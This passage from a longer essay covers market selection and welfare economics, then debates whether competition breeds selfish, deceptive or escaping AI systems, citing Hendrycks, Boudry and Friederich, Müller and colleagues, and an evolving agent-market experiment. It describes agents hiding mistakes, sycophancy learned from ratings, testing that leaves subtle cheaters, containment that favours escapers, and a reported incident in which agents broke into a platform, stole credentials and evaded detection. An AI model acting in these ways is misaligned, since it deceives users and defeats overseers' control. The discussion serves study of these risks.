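A fund can still serve its owners well while its share of wealth shrinks. After 100 years, the fund that spends 1% a year has 48 times its starting wealth. If the law protects its property, it can go on paying for what its owners value. Losing share matters most for things that some people can gain only if others have less, such as land, political influence and military power.

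### The slack that selection leaves

Selection also leaves room for behavior that doesn't serve growth. A habit that costs 0.1% of wealth a year takes about 700 years to halve its holder's wealth relative to a rival's. The weak link between firms' productivity and their growth suggests that selection among real firms is weak too. An owner who closes a bakery on Sundays for religious reasons may never notice the cost.

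A handicap can become an advantage when others prefer those who have it. A peacock's tail is heavy and conspicuous, but it spreads because peahens choose mates that have one. Likewise, if customers prefer a bakery whose owner closes on Sundays out of principle, that principle helps the bakery grow.

Bostrom suspected that some of the support for art and humor would disappear. Both may have evolved partly as displays of ability that are hard to fake, and future agents could verify one another's abilities more easily, for instance through tests. That would remove the reward for displays that people value only as evidence of ability. It would not affect music that people buy because they love it, as long as they still have money to spend.

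## Whether a market maximizes anyone's welfare

Growth, profit and wealth belong to particular firms and investors, but people who praise markets usually mean that markets give people in general what they want. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that an "invisible hand" can lead people who seek their own gain to benefit society. Economists later turned this idea into a theorem, which requires stronger conditions than Smith's phrase suggests.

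### The first welfare theorem

In a competitive equilibrium, people want to buy exactly as much of each good as firms want to sell at the going prices. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics holds that such an equilibrium is Pareto optimal, which means nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. The theorem assumes that no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices, and that everything people care about has a price. It also assumes that people know what they are buying, choose what they like best among the things they can afford, and would always like a little more of something.

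To prove this, suppose another use of the same resources would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as they spend now, because otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something extra. So the new baskets together cost more than everyone's combined income. But that income includes all the firms' profits, and the firms already produce the most valuable output they can at current prices, so the economy can't produce the new baskets.

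None of this shows that a market will reach equilibrium. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that some simple economies never reach it through the price adjustments that textbooks describe (Sunder 2023, *The importance of structural rationality*). Blume and Easley's bread and butter economy, which swings endlessly, is another example.

Pareto optimality is also a weak standard. An economy where one person owns all the bread and everyone else starves is Pareto optimal as long as the owner would rather keep every loaf. Earlier economists wanted to maximize total welfare, the sum of everyone's utility. Lange (1942), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, points out that this requires weighing one person's gains against another's losses, and it is unclear how anyone could measure both on the same scale.

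### A sum weighted by wealth

A competitive market does maximize a sum of utilities, but some people count for more in it than others. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that an equilibrium maximizes

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

within the limits of the economy's resources and technology. Here Uᵢ is person i's utility, and the weight αᵢ is inversely proportional to that person's marginal utility of income, which is the utility they would get from one more dollar. A dollar usually adds less to a rich person's utility than to a poor person's, so the rich have larger weights.

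The weights work because, in equilibrium, each person buys bread until an extra loaf adds utility equal to its price times their marginal utility of income. Multiplying by the person's weight cancels their marginal utility of income and leaves the price, which is the same for everyone. Moving a loaf from one person to another therefore can't raise the weighted sum of utilities. Negishi's proof assumes that extra consumption never adds more utility than earlier consumption did, and that firms do not become more productive by getting bigger.

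To find the weights, Negishi starts with arbitrary ones and finds the allocation that maximizes the weighted sum. Some people's baskets will cost more than their income and others' will cost less. Lowering the weights of the first group and raising those of the second brings spending closer to income. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights needs no further change, and each person's weight in that set depends on what they own.

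Suppose Ann and Ben each have utility equal to the logarithm of the number of loaves they eat. Ann owns 90 of the city's 100 loaves and Ben owns 10. One more loaf would add about 1/90 to Ann's utility and 1/10 to Ben's, so Ann's weight is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi weights gives the general rule that with logarithmic utility, each person's weight is their lifetime wealth.

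| Ann's loaves | Ben's loaves | Change in equally weighted sum | Change in Negishi's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 89 | 11 | +0.084 | −0.0005 |
| 50 | 50 | +1.02 | −0.37 |

Giving Ben some of Ann's bread would greatly raise the equally weighted sum, but any such gift would lower Negishi's. A change that gave Ann two more loaves and took one from Ben would raise Negishi's sum, even though Ben would lose a tenth of his food.

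The weighted sum that the market maximizes therefore depends on who owns what. If a tax moved 40 loaves from Ann to Ben, the same market would maximize the equally weighted sum. Competition among investors also changes the weights, as wealth moves toward patient and well-informed people. If AI-run companies did most of an economy's buying, the largest weights would belong to whoever controlled their spending.

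Some economists have used Negishi's weights in climate models that look for the policy with the highest global welfare. Stanton (2010) explains that with equal weights, these models would recommend equalizing incomes across world regions. Negishi weights prevent this by freezing the current distribution of income, and most users of the models have hardly heard of them. Stanton considers the resulting advice optimal only in a world where redistribution cannot happen. Equitable Growth objects that it would not be optimal even there. Suppose Ann could give up one loaf to prevent Ben from losing 0.9 loaves. This would lower Negishi's sum, although Ben's gain in utility would be about eight times Ann's loss.

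### When one quantity describes a market

A maximand is useful if it helps people make predictions. Samuelson's Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), gives the example of light. The rule that light leaves a mirror at the same angle at which it arrived doesn't explain why legs look bent in the bath. The principle that light takes the quickest path explains both the reflection and the bending, since light travels more slowly in water, and it does so without implying that light has a goal.

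Samuelson's economic example is a firm that buys 99 inputs. Describing how much it buys at every combination of prices takes 99 functions, one for each input. If the firm maximizes profit, all 99 can be derived from a single function, and they constrain one another. For example, if the firm buys more caviar when fertilizer gets more expensive, it must also buy more fertilizer when caviar gets more expensive. We can predict this even if nobody has ever seen the price of caviar change. A firm that follows a rule of thumb need not behave this way. Samuelson complained that people who argued over whether corporations maximize profits never asked what observable difference it would make.

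A whole market can fail this kind of test even if everyone in it maximizes. When the price of bread rises, bakers get richer and their customers poorer, so Negishi's weights change with the price. By the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, the combined demand of perfectly rational consumers can respond to prices in almost any way.

Samuelson also described the accelerator-multiplier model of booms and slumps, which "can in no useful sense be related to a maximum problem". In this model, firms invest more when sales are growing, and their investment raises other people's incomes and therefore sales. A version of the model for Europe could be stable with the numbers for 1950 and with those for 1970, but unstable with the exact average of the two sets. When one of Samuelson's students extended the model to many industries and countries, the result was largely a catalog of possible outcomes.

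A market can also maximize a quantity that nobody cares about. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) notes that a monopoly maximizes its profit, while a competitive industry behaves as if someone were maximizing social welfare. Slade then derives the conditions under which the firms in an oligopoly, a market with a few large firms, act as if someone were maximizing a "fictitious" objective.

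The two bakeries that sell crates of bread at a price of 100 minus their total output, with a cost of $10 a crate, meet such conditions. If A bakes a crates and B bakes b, the quantity is

F = 90(a + b) − a² − b² − ab

When either bakery changes its output, F changes by exactly as much as that bakery's profit. Each bakery therefore increases F by pursuing only its own profit.

| Crates from each bakery | Joint profit | Gains of buyers and bakeries together | F |
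|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | $2,025 | $3,037.50 | 2,531 |
| 30 | $1,800 | $3,600 | 2,700 |
| 45 | $0 | $4,050 | 2,025 |

Joint profit is highest at 22.5 crates each, which is what the bakeries would choose if they merged. The total gains are highest at 45. F is highest at 30, where neither bakery can earn more by changing its output alone. A regulator who knew F could predict this market's output but could not tell from F whether that output was too high or too low. Slade shows that where a function like F exists, any equilibrium that does not maximize it is almost always unstable.

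### Traders who bid at random

When a market comes close to the greatest possible gains, either clever traders or good rules could be the cause. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, separated these explanations by replacing the traders with programs that were not clever at all.

The experiment grew out of a course on program trading that Shyam Sunder taught after the 1987 stock market crash. The students traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked Sunder to write one too. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a single line of code that picked prices at random. A market of twelve copies did about as well as a market of people, and Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug.

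*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design of Gode and Sunder's published experiment. Each of its five markets had 12 traders, some buyers and some sellers. Buyers knew only what each unit was worth to them, and sellers only what each unit cost them. Anyone could announce a price at any time. When a bid reached or passed an asking price, the two traders exchanged a unit at whichever price came first, and all other offers lapsed. The experiment compared graduate business students with two kinds of program. "Unconstrained" programs picked any whole number from 1 to 200 at random. "Constrained" programs also picked at random but never bid more than a unit was worth to them or asked less than it cost.

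The students and the constrained programs both achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, while the unconstrained programs achieved less than 90%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of this kind of auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) uses an example to show what the auction contributes. Five buyers value a unit at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and five sellers have costs of $9, $7, $5, $3 and $1. The total gain is greatest, at $15, if the first three buyers trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. If the $10 buyer trades with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $7 seller and so on, nobody loses money, but the total gain is only $5. The auction makes this less likely because only the highest bid and the lowest asking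 price count. If buyers bid at random between zero and their own value, the $10 buyer bids $5 on average and the $2 buyer bids $1, so the buyers who value the unit most tend to trade first.

Much of the later criticism concerns the constraint against trading at a loss. Gode and Sunder treated it as a budget limit that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that a budget limits what buyers can pay, which may be far more than the good is worth to them. An organizer can't stop a rich buyer from paying $12 for something worth $10 to them, because only the buyer knows what it is worth to them. The constraint is a form of rationality that the programmers gave the traders, and the unconstrained programs show how much the market's efficiency depends on it. But Tubaro points out that refusing to lose money takes much less rationality than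 maximizing.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged. In a typical trading period, prices had a standard deviation of 8.53 with constrained programs and 1.70 with people. They compare the constrained programs' prices to those on a grain exchange where one contract sells for $624, the next for $371 and the one after that for $736. With a simple program that learned from earlier offers, the standard deviation was 1.74, close to the figure for people.

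The result also depends on an auction rule that cancels all standing offers after each trade, so the programs draw new prices each time. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this rule and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for efficiency, while learning helps a lot. The auction still does better than other ways of trading one unit at a time. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, a replication, likewise traces the original results to an unnoticed assumption about the trading procedure.

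The rules therefore did much of the optimizing of the traders' total gain in dollars, as long as traders knew what things were worth to them and refused to lose money. That total ignores who receives the gains. Like Negishi's sum, it favors people with money, since outside the laboratory what someone will pay for a loaf depends partly on how much money they have.

### Harm to others and manipulation of buyers

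Gode and Sunder's measure of efficiency also leaves out everyone who doesn't trade. Suppose a loaf costs $2 to bake and is worth $3 to a customer, and the smoke from baking it does $1.50 of damage to the neighbors. The baker and the customer gain $1 between them, so a market in these loaves could score 100% even though each sale leaves people as a whole 50 cents worse off.

Economists call the smoke a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the trade. The first step in the proof of the welfare theorem fails when there is an externality. Ann might prefer a basket with fewer loaves and cleaner air, and might be able to afford it, but she can't buy it because no shop sells clean air.

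*The Evolution of the Market*, an essay on Friedrich Hayek's theory of how markets arose, explains their spread by the same fact, that each trade benefits the people who make it, whatever it does to others. Suppose a few members of a community that lives by farming and fishing begin to trade with a richer group. They do better than their neighbors, who then imitate them, and the catch may grow until no fish are left. Markets would have spread just as easily if the losses had outweighed the gains, so their spread is not evidence that they are good for people.

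Sellers can also profit at the expense of their own customers. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that increases their harvest but makes coffee drinkers ill. Until the drinkers find out, growers who use it can undersell those who don't. He also describes Las Vegas casinos, which profit from a quirk in how the brain responds to rewards.

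The casino is the harder case for the welfare theorem, because better information may not help. In the theorem, people's preferences are whatever they act on when they buy. If an advertisement makes someone willing to pay $3 for a cake they will regret, the sale counts as a gain.

### Races that every competitor would like to end

Alexander's essay is mainly about competition that leaves all the competitors worse off. One of its examples, retold in Nintil's critical reply *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month.

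| | One farm's income with a filter | Without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| All other farms filter | $700 | $999 |
| No other farm filters | −$299 | $0 |

A farm is $299 better off without a filter, whatever the others do. If every farmer therefore goes without one, each farm earns nothing instead of $700. The lake resembles the market that dirty firms took over, except that the farmers can foresee this outcome and still have no reason to install a filter alone.

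Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races and in the housing market. If couples take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, the same families may end up in the same houses with less time for their children. In general, those who sacrifice something they value to compete get ahead, and the rest have to do the same or lose. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without what they sacrificed.

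Alexander accepts that competition often rewards firms for serving people. A coffee plantation has to grow coffee that people like and offer wages that workers will accept. Nintil gives this more importance, arguing that firms must satisfy customers, workers and shareholders at once, and that in rich countries laboratories and courts would soon catch a firm that poisoned people. But a firm has this reason to please people only while it needs them. If a robot could pick coffee more cheaply, the plantation would no longer have to please its pickers. Nintil answers that the pickers could do other work, or that customers who cared could pay extra for hand-picked coffee. The pickers' Negishi weight would then depend on how well that other work paid, because most of them own little besides their labor.

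Nintil also argues that many races stop. The world's nuclear stockpile has shrunk since the Cold War, and some countries have no army at all. Research that Nintil cites found no race to the bottom in emissions, in which governments competing for business would keep loosening their limits on pollution. One reason races stop may be that people are not entirely selfish. Another is that most real dilemmas repeat, so people can reward those who cooperated last time.

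These examples are good evidence that such races don't always run to the end, but weaker evidence that they stop by themselves. The deepest cuts in nuclear weapons involved treaties between two governments that owned most of the warheads and could inspect each other's. A thousand fish farmers would find it harder to reach an agreement and inspect one another, and each would still save $299 a month by cheating.

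Ending a race is also not always good for everyone else. Nintil praises the merger of PayPal and X.com, two rivals whose employees had been working themselves to exhaustion. If the two bakeries merged, their joint profit would rise by $225, but they would bake 15 fewer crates, and their customers would lose $787.50.

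## Whether AI systems are bred by people or selected blindly

So far, competition has determined which firms and investors grow. If AI agents do more of the work, it will also determine which agents people keep, copy and build on. Some researchers expect this to spread AI systems that look after themselves in ways that harm people. Others expect it to shape AI to suit people, as breeders shaped dogs.

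### From selection to selfishness

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the case for the first view. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ from one another, resemble earlier AI systems, and spread at different rates.
2. In such a population, selection tends to favor selfish traits.
3. Competition among companies and among states is so strong that selection, more than developers' intentions, will determine which AI systems spread.
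4. Therefore, the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

The first premise restates Lewontin's conditions, and AI meets them easily. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse the designs and data that worked before. Hendrycks adds that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime.

"Selfish" here means any behavior that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. By this definition, a program that takes over a bakery's ordering and leaves the clerk without a job has behaved selfishly toward the clerk.

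Defining selfishness this broadly makes the second premise easy to accept but the conclusion less alarming. Being useful to people also helps an AI system spread, as Hendrycks says. The conclusion is alarming only if the traits that spread include deceiving people, gathering power and resisting shutdown. Hendrycks accepts that a selfish agent doesn't have to gather power or preserve itself, since it might spread its information better by giving resources to similar agents or even sacrificing itself for them.

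He therefore gives separate reasons to expect the dangerous traits. An owner is more likely to switch off an agent that is easy to remove than one that runs the payroll and the stockroom. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law". People who train AI reward the answers they believe are true, which can teach a model to tell them what they already think.

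People can cancel these advantages. A bakery owner who knows that an agent is hard to remove, for example, can refuse to buy it.

### Who decides what gets copied

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first premise needs only Lewontin's minimal conditions, which breeding also meets, but the evidence for the second premise comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved without anyone breeding them.

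Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. But people often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds became gentle and obedient.

This is domesticated selection, in which people decide which variants to copy, whereas in blind selection no one with foresight decides. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, because most choose their own mates.

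Boudry and Friederich claim that the traits that spread among AI systems depend on what the breeders want, so selfishness is not the default. They don't claim that domestication makes AI safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Hendrycks anticipated this reply in an appendix. He sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, because developers who select AI systems to beat their rivals' products are doing what competition requires. And if one developer breeds a less selfish agent, someone else may build a more selfish one that outcompetes it.

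This is a good reason to doubt that breeders are free to choose. But it doesn't justify the second premise, because dog breeders also competed to sell the dogs people wanted. Competition makes breeders follow their customers, so whether it spreads selfish AI depends on what customers reward and what they can notice.

### More and less Darwinian populations

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that AI development resembles evolution in the wild closely enough for the comparison to work. They use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework, which places populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into those that evolve and those that don't.

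In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes in design lead to small changes in success, and success depends more on the individual's own features than on luck. Other populations are marginal cases. Most computer viruses copy themselves without ever varying, and an empire can outgrow its neighbors without having anything like offspring.

| | Typical wild animals | AI systems |
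|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random errors, at most about one per 10 billion letters of DNA copied | Largely deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rivals' products |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, buyers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich think selection weakens when developers borrow freely from one another, because the lines of descent become tangled. This seems to be the weakest of the contrasts. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, which makes resistance spread faster. In the Price equation, a trait needs only to correlate with success and persist, even if its carriers don't have separate lines of descent.

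The last row matters most, as Boudry and Friederich themselves say. Engineers use foresight twice in AI development, first to predict which changes will help and then to decide which results to keep. The second step has more influence, because even if every change were random, the population would move toward whatever the people choosing among the results preferred.

### Airplanes, reactors and cigarettes

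Hendrycks's third premise implies that competition will erode safety, and he thinks it already has. Engineers could inspect the rules Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, followed when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but have abilities their makers didn't plan and don't fully understand.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI with two other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, and an airline that neglects it can be ruined. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

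Nuclear power developed similarly. It became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting deaths from accidents, although some early critics had predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would let safety standards slip.

These cases disprove the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous. But both industries were under pressure to improve safety that AI developers may not face. Airline customers bear much of the risk of a crash, and crashes are hard to hide. A reactor accident can harm people who never bought the reactor's electricity, so regulators had to supply much of the pressure. Boudry later mentions the less comforting case of tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible.

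Boudry and Friederich concede two differences between AI and their examples, the first being AI's breadth of use. Nuclear engineers can study specific failures, such as a loss of coolant, but AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways, including some that nobody has thought of. They answer that wide use also brings many kinds of testing and regulation, so no single pressure would favor selfishness. That answer works only if the pressures differ, and they may overlap. A bank, a school and a bakery may all keep the AI agents whose reports they enjoy reading, even though they need the agents for different work.

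The second difference is opacity, since engineers often can't explain why a model does what it does. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants by accident, but their selection wasn't blind, because they knew what they wanted and could throw out a bad variety once they found it.

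### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *PNAS*, April 2026), by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, makes nearly the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. It separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

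An early program called Tierra is an example of blind selection. It filled a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves and competed for space and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for either.

Müller and colleagues think breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders changed traits that had no effect on the breeders' control over reproduction. Breeding a cow to give more milk, for example, doesn't make it better at escaping. But AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system escape control.

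In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that programmers have made chess programs smarter for decades without making them harder to control. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't give a program a motive to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves. If customers want agents that find security holes in computer networks, developers will breed agents with the skills to break out of the developers' own networks. The agents may not use those skills, but the people in charge will have less room for error.

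Another disagreement is over whether selection by many different people still resembles breeding. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it. A company may select for obedience, while others who adapt its model may select for holding users' attention or evading filters. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that it looks like traditional farming, in which thousands of people shaped the breeds they kept, often without thinking about it. He also expects people's varied tastes to pull AI in many directions, as they did with dogs.

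Boudry published a shorter version of this essay as a commentary in *PNAS*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, the failure will happen about once a day.

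Testing can also change which failures remain. Suppose a developer has 100 agents that cheat crudely and 100 that cheat subtly, and the tests catch 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Half the cheaters are gone, but 90% of those left are subtle. If the developer builds the next generation from agents that passed, cheating will be rarer but harder to find. Müller and colleagues likewise argue that attempts to contain AI systems that copy themselves would favor the systems best at escaping, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

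In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that opaque breeding carries risks but repeats that it was normal for most of history. He also denies that current AI systems deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth whose wings imitate an owl's eyes has more offspring if the trick works, whereas a language model in use gains nothing by fooling someone. But this argument overlooks training. If a false answer fools the person or program grading it, training strengthens whatever produced that answer, even if the model has no stake in its own survival.

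The two sides also disagree about how soon AI might escape domestication. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. Boudry has written that current systems want only what people have programmed into them. A reader objected, citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reader wrote that the agents stole credentials and used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to evade detection, and saw this as a form of self-preservation.

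Nobody had asked the agents to break in, which counts against Boudry. But the break-in doesn't show that they were trying to survive or multiply. Developers train agents to score well on tests, and that training may also have made them willing to get around obstacles. If so, breeding produced this behavior, and blind selection isn't needed to explain it.

Boudry and his critics agree on banning the release of AI agents that copy themselves in the wild. Boudry doubts that such agents would end civilization, because computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until someone works out how to measure which one describes a given AI system.

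### Darwin's unconscious selection

In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin described unconscious selection, which lies between natural selection and methodical selection, in which a breeder sets out to change a breed. His example was a man who keeps pointers. The man buys the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, without intending to change the breed. If many owners do the same for a century, the breed changes anyway.

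Market competition among AI agents belongs in this middle category. A bakery owner who picks an ordering agent looks ahead to the bakery's orders, but nobody in the market is thinking about which agents will be common in ten years. Boudry is right that this differs from blind selection, since traits that every buyer can see and dislikes will struggle to spread. But as Hendrycks points out, people can do all the choosing and still get an overall result that none of them chose.

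How a trait fares therefore depends largely on whether buyers can see it. Darwin wrote that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters", and the same applies to someone buying software. Suppose two ordering agents make the same number of mistakes, but one reports them all and the other hides half. Owners who see fewer mistakes are happier, so the agent that hides mistakes loses 3% of its customers each month, while the honest one loses 5%. If they start with equal numbers of customers and neither gains new ones, after three years the agent that hides mistakes has 2.1 times as many customers as the honest one, even though every owner was trying to buy accuracy.

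A harm that buyers can see may also spread if it falls on someone else, as the smoke from the cheap ovens did. Owners might know that their purchasing agent misleads suppliers and keep it for that reason.

### Selection for pleasing people

User approval has already changed a widely used model in a way its makers didn't intend. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that, among other changes, it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released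 it.

The users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down were rating single answers, not choosing a chatbot that would flatter everyone. Yet the case also supports Boudry and Friederich, because OpenAI saw the result, disliked it and reversed it. OpenAI could act quickly because the flattery was obvious, whereas developers would be slower to notice a problem with an agent that hides its mistakes.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, expects selection on AI to normally produce systems that please people. Evolution has given living things drives that help them survive. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because ancestors that swallowed such berries were more likely to die of poison. Language models instead produce answers for people and take their goals from users' requests, so selection for usefulness should make them submissive and sycophantic rather than selfish.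 Heylighen worries more about chatbots that confirm their users' mistaken beliefs than about chatbots that seize power.

This describes chatbots well but is less convincing for agents that pursue a goal for weeks. Heylighen treats goals as characteristic of living things, but even a thermostat has a goal. An agent that a firm trains to increase profits could work around obstacles, including people, without any drive to preserve itself for its own sake.

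Ramsey and Tao titled their 2026 paper *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, and the flattering chatbot illustrates how selection can do harm without producing selfish agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that the harm doesn't require the agents to plan, or even to know that they are competing. Breeding AI to be docile removes one danger, but a docile system can still do harm by giving people what they reward.

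### When AI systems do the breeding

The comparison with dogs assumes that the breeder is human. Harris instead considers AI systems that design their successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that an intelligent system doing this would plan its own evolution, so the selection still wouldn't be blind. They may be right, but people would no longer be doing the planning, and the next generation's traits would depend on what that system was trying to achieve.

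Human control might also end because AI systems begin to spread on their own. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people can shape how AI evolves while they control it, but they can't guarantee that it will stay aligned with their interests afterward. One of Boudry's readers offered a more hopeful comparison with feral dogs, which are still much friendlier to people than wolves are because they inherit traits people bred into their ancestors. How long such traits last depends on how quickly generations pass, and a dog needs at least several months to produce the next generation, while an AI agent might need only minutes.

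## Experiments with AI agents under competitive pressure

Several research teams have put AI agents into simulated markets and recorded how their behavior changes. A change may involve a goal holder, such as a developer who trained the model to win customers, or an agent that lost a sale and rewrote its own instructions to win the next one. Behavior can also change without a goal holder, when the market only removes some agents and copies others.

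### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market of this last kind, in which 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents got the same question in each round, and a typical one was (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They all ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a task.

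Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had a model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

The researchers ran this market ten times under each of two payment rules. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to get 80% of its answers right to break even. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. A token is a piece of text, often a short word, and AI companies commonly charge by the token.

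Ten more runs had no money. In this neutral condition, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. These runs show how prompts drift when a model keeps rewriting them without selection.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
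| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The token market ended up full of agents that gave wrong answers, even though it didn't reward wrong answers. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, so accuracy fell when charging for text removed them. Accuracy was a correlated trait here, like the smoke from the cheap ovens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between answer length and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from the market.

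No agent could have planned this, because the agents had no information about how the market paid, no feedback on their answers, no memory of earlier rounds and no way to communicate. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rules either, so it couldn't aim its changes at higher profits.

The inherited prompts are in plain English, so anyone can read what evolved. The original prompt contained only a description of the agent as an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service and an instruction to submit its answer with a tool. By the last rounds, prompts in the accuracy market contained lines such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

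Selection was harsher in the token market, where about two agents went bankrupt per round. In eight of the ten runs, all 20 agents at the end descended from a single member of the original 20, which never happened in the neutral condition. Selection was still unfinished in round 25, when the average agent wrote 160 tokens to earn 100 units and so was losing 60 units and heading for bankruptcy.

Selection may not explain all of the improvement in the accuracy market, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, which had no selection. That was about half the rise in the accuracy market, and it was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.039) but not after (p = 0.117). The rewriting model may tend to make prompts more elaborate, an effect that would belong to the within-type term of the Price equation. Accuracy still ended significantly higher in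 the accuracy market than in the neutral runs, but answer length did not. The evidence from the token market is stronger, because any drift toward more elaborate prompts would have worked against the collapse.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe the design as close to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. The agents didn't trade or set prices, and no agent's income depended on how the others answered. The experiment used one model and one simple task, after a pilot in which the researchers adjusted the number of rounds, the population size and the rewriting instruction. Neither market charged for both errors and text. The study therefore shows that selection among AI agents can ruin a trait that no one priced, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

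Results may also differ between models. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another, and the better-scoring half of each generation survived to advise the next. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and decreased among GPT-4o agents. These agents did know the rules, so they could have been strategizing.

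### Selection for what the designers want

The same mechanism can be useful when the market pays for the right thing. In the *Economy of Minds* experiment (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. The winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step and collects any reward its own step earns. An agent can therefore profit by leaving the problem in a state that others will pay to work on. The system removes bankrupt agents and adds rewritten copies of rich ones.

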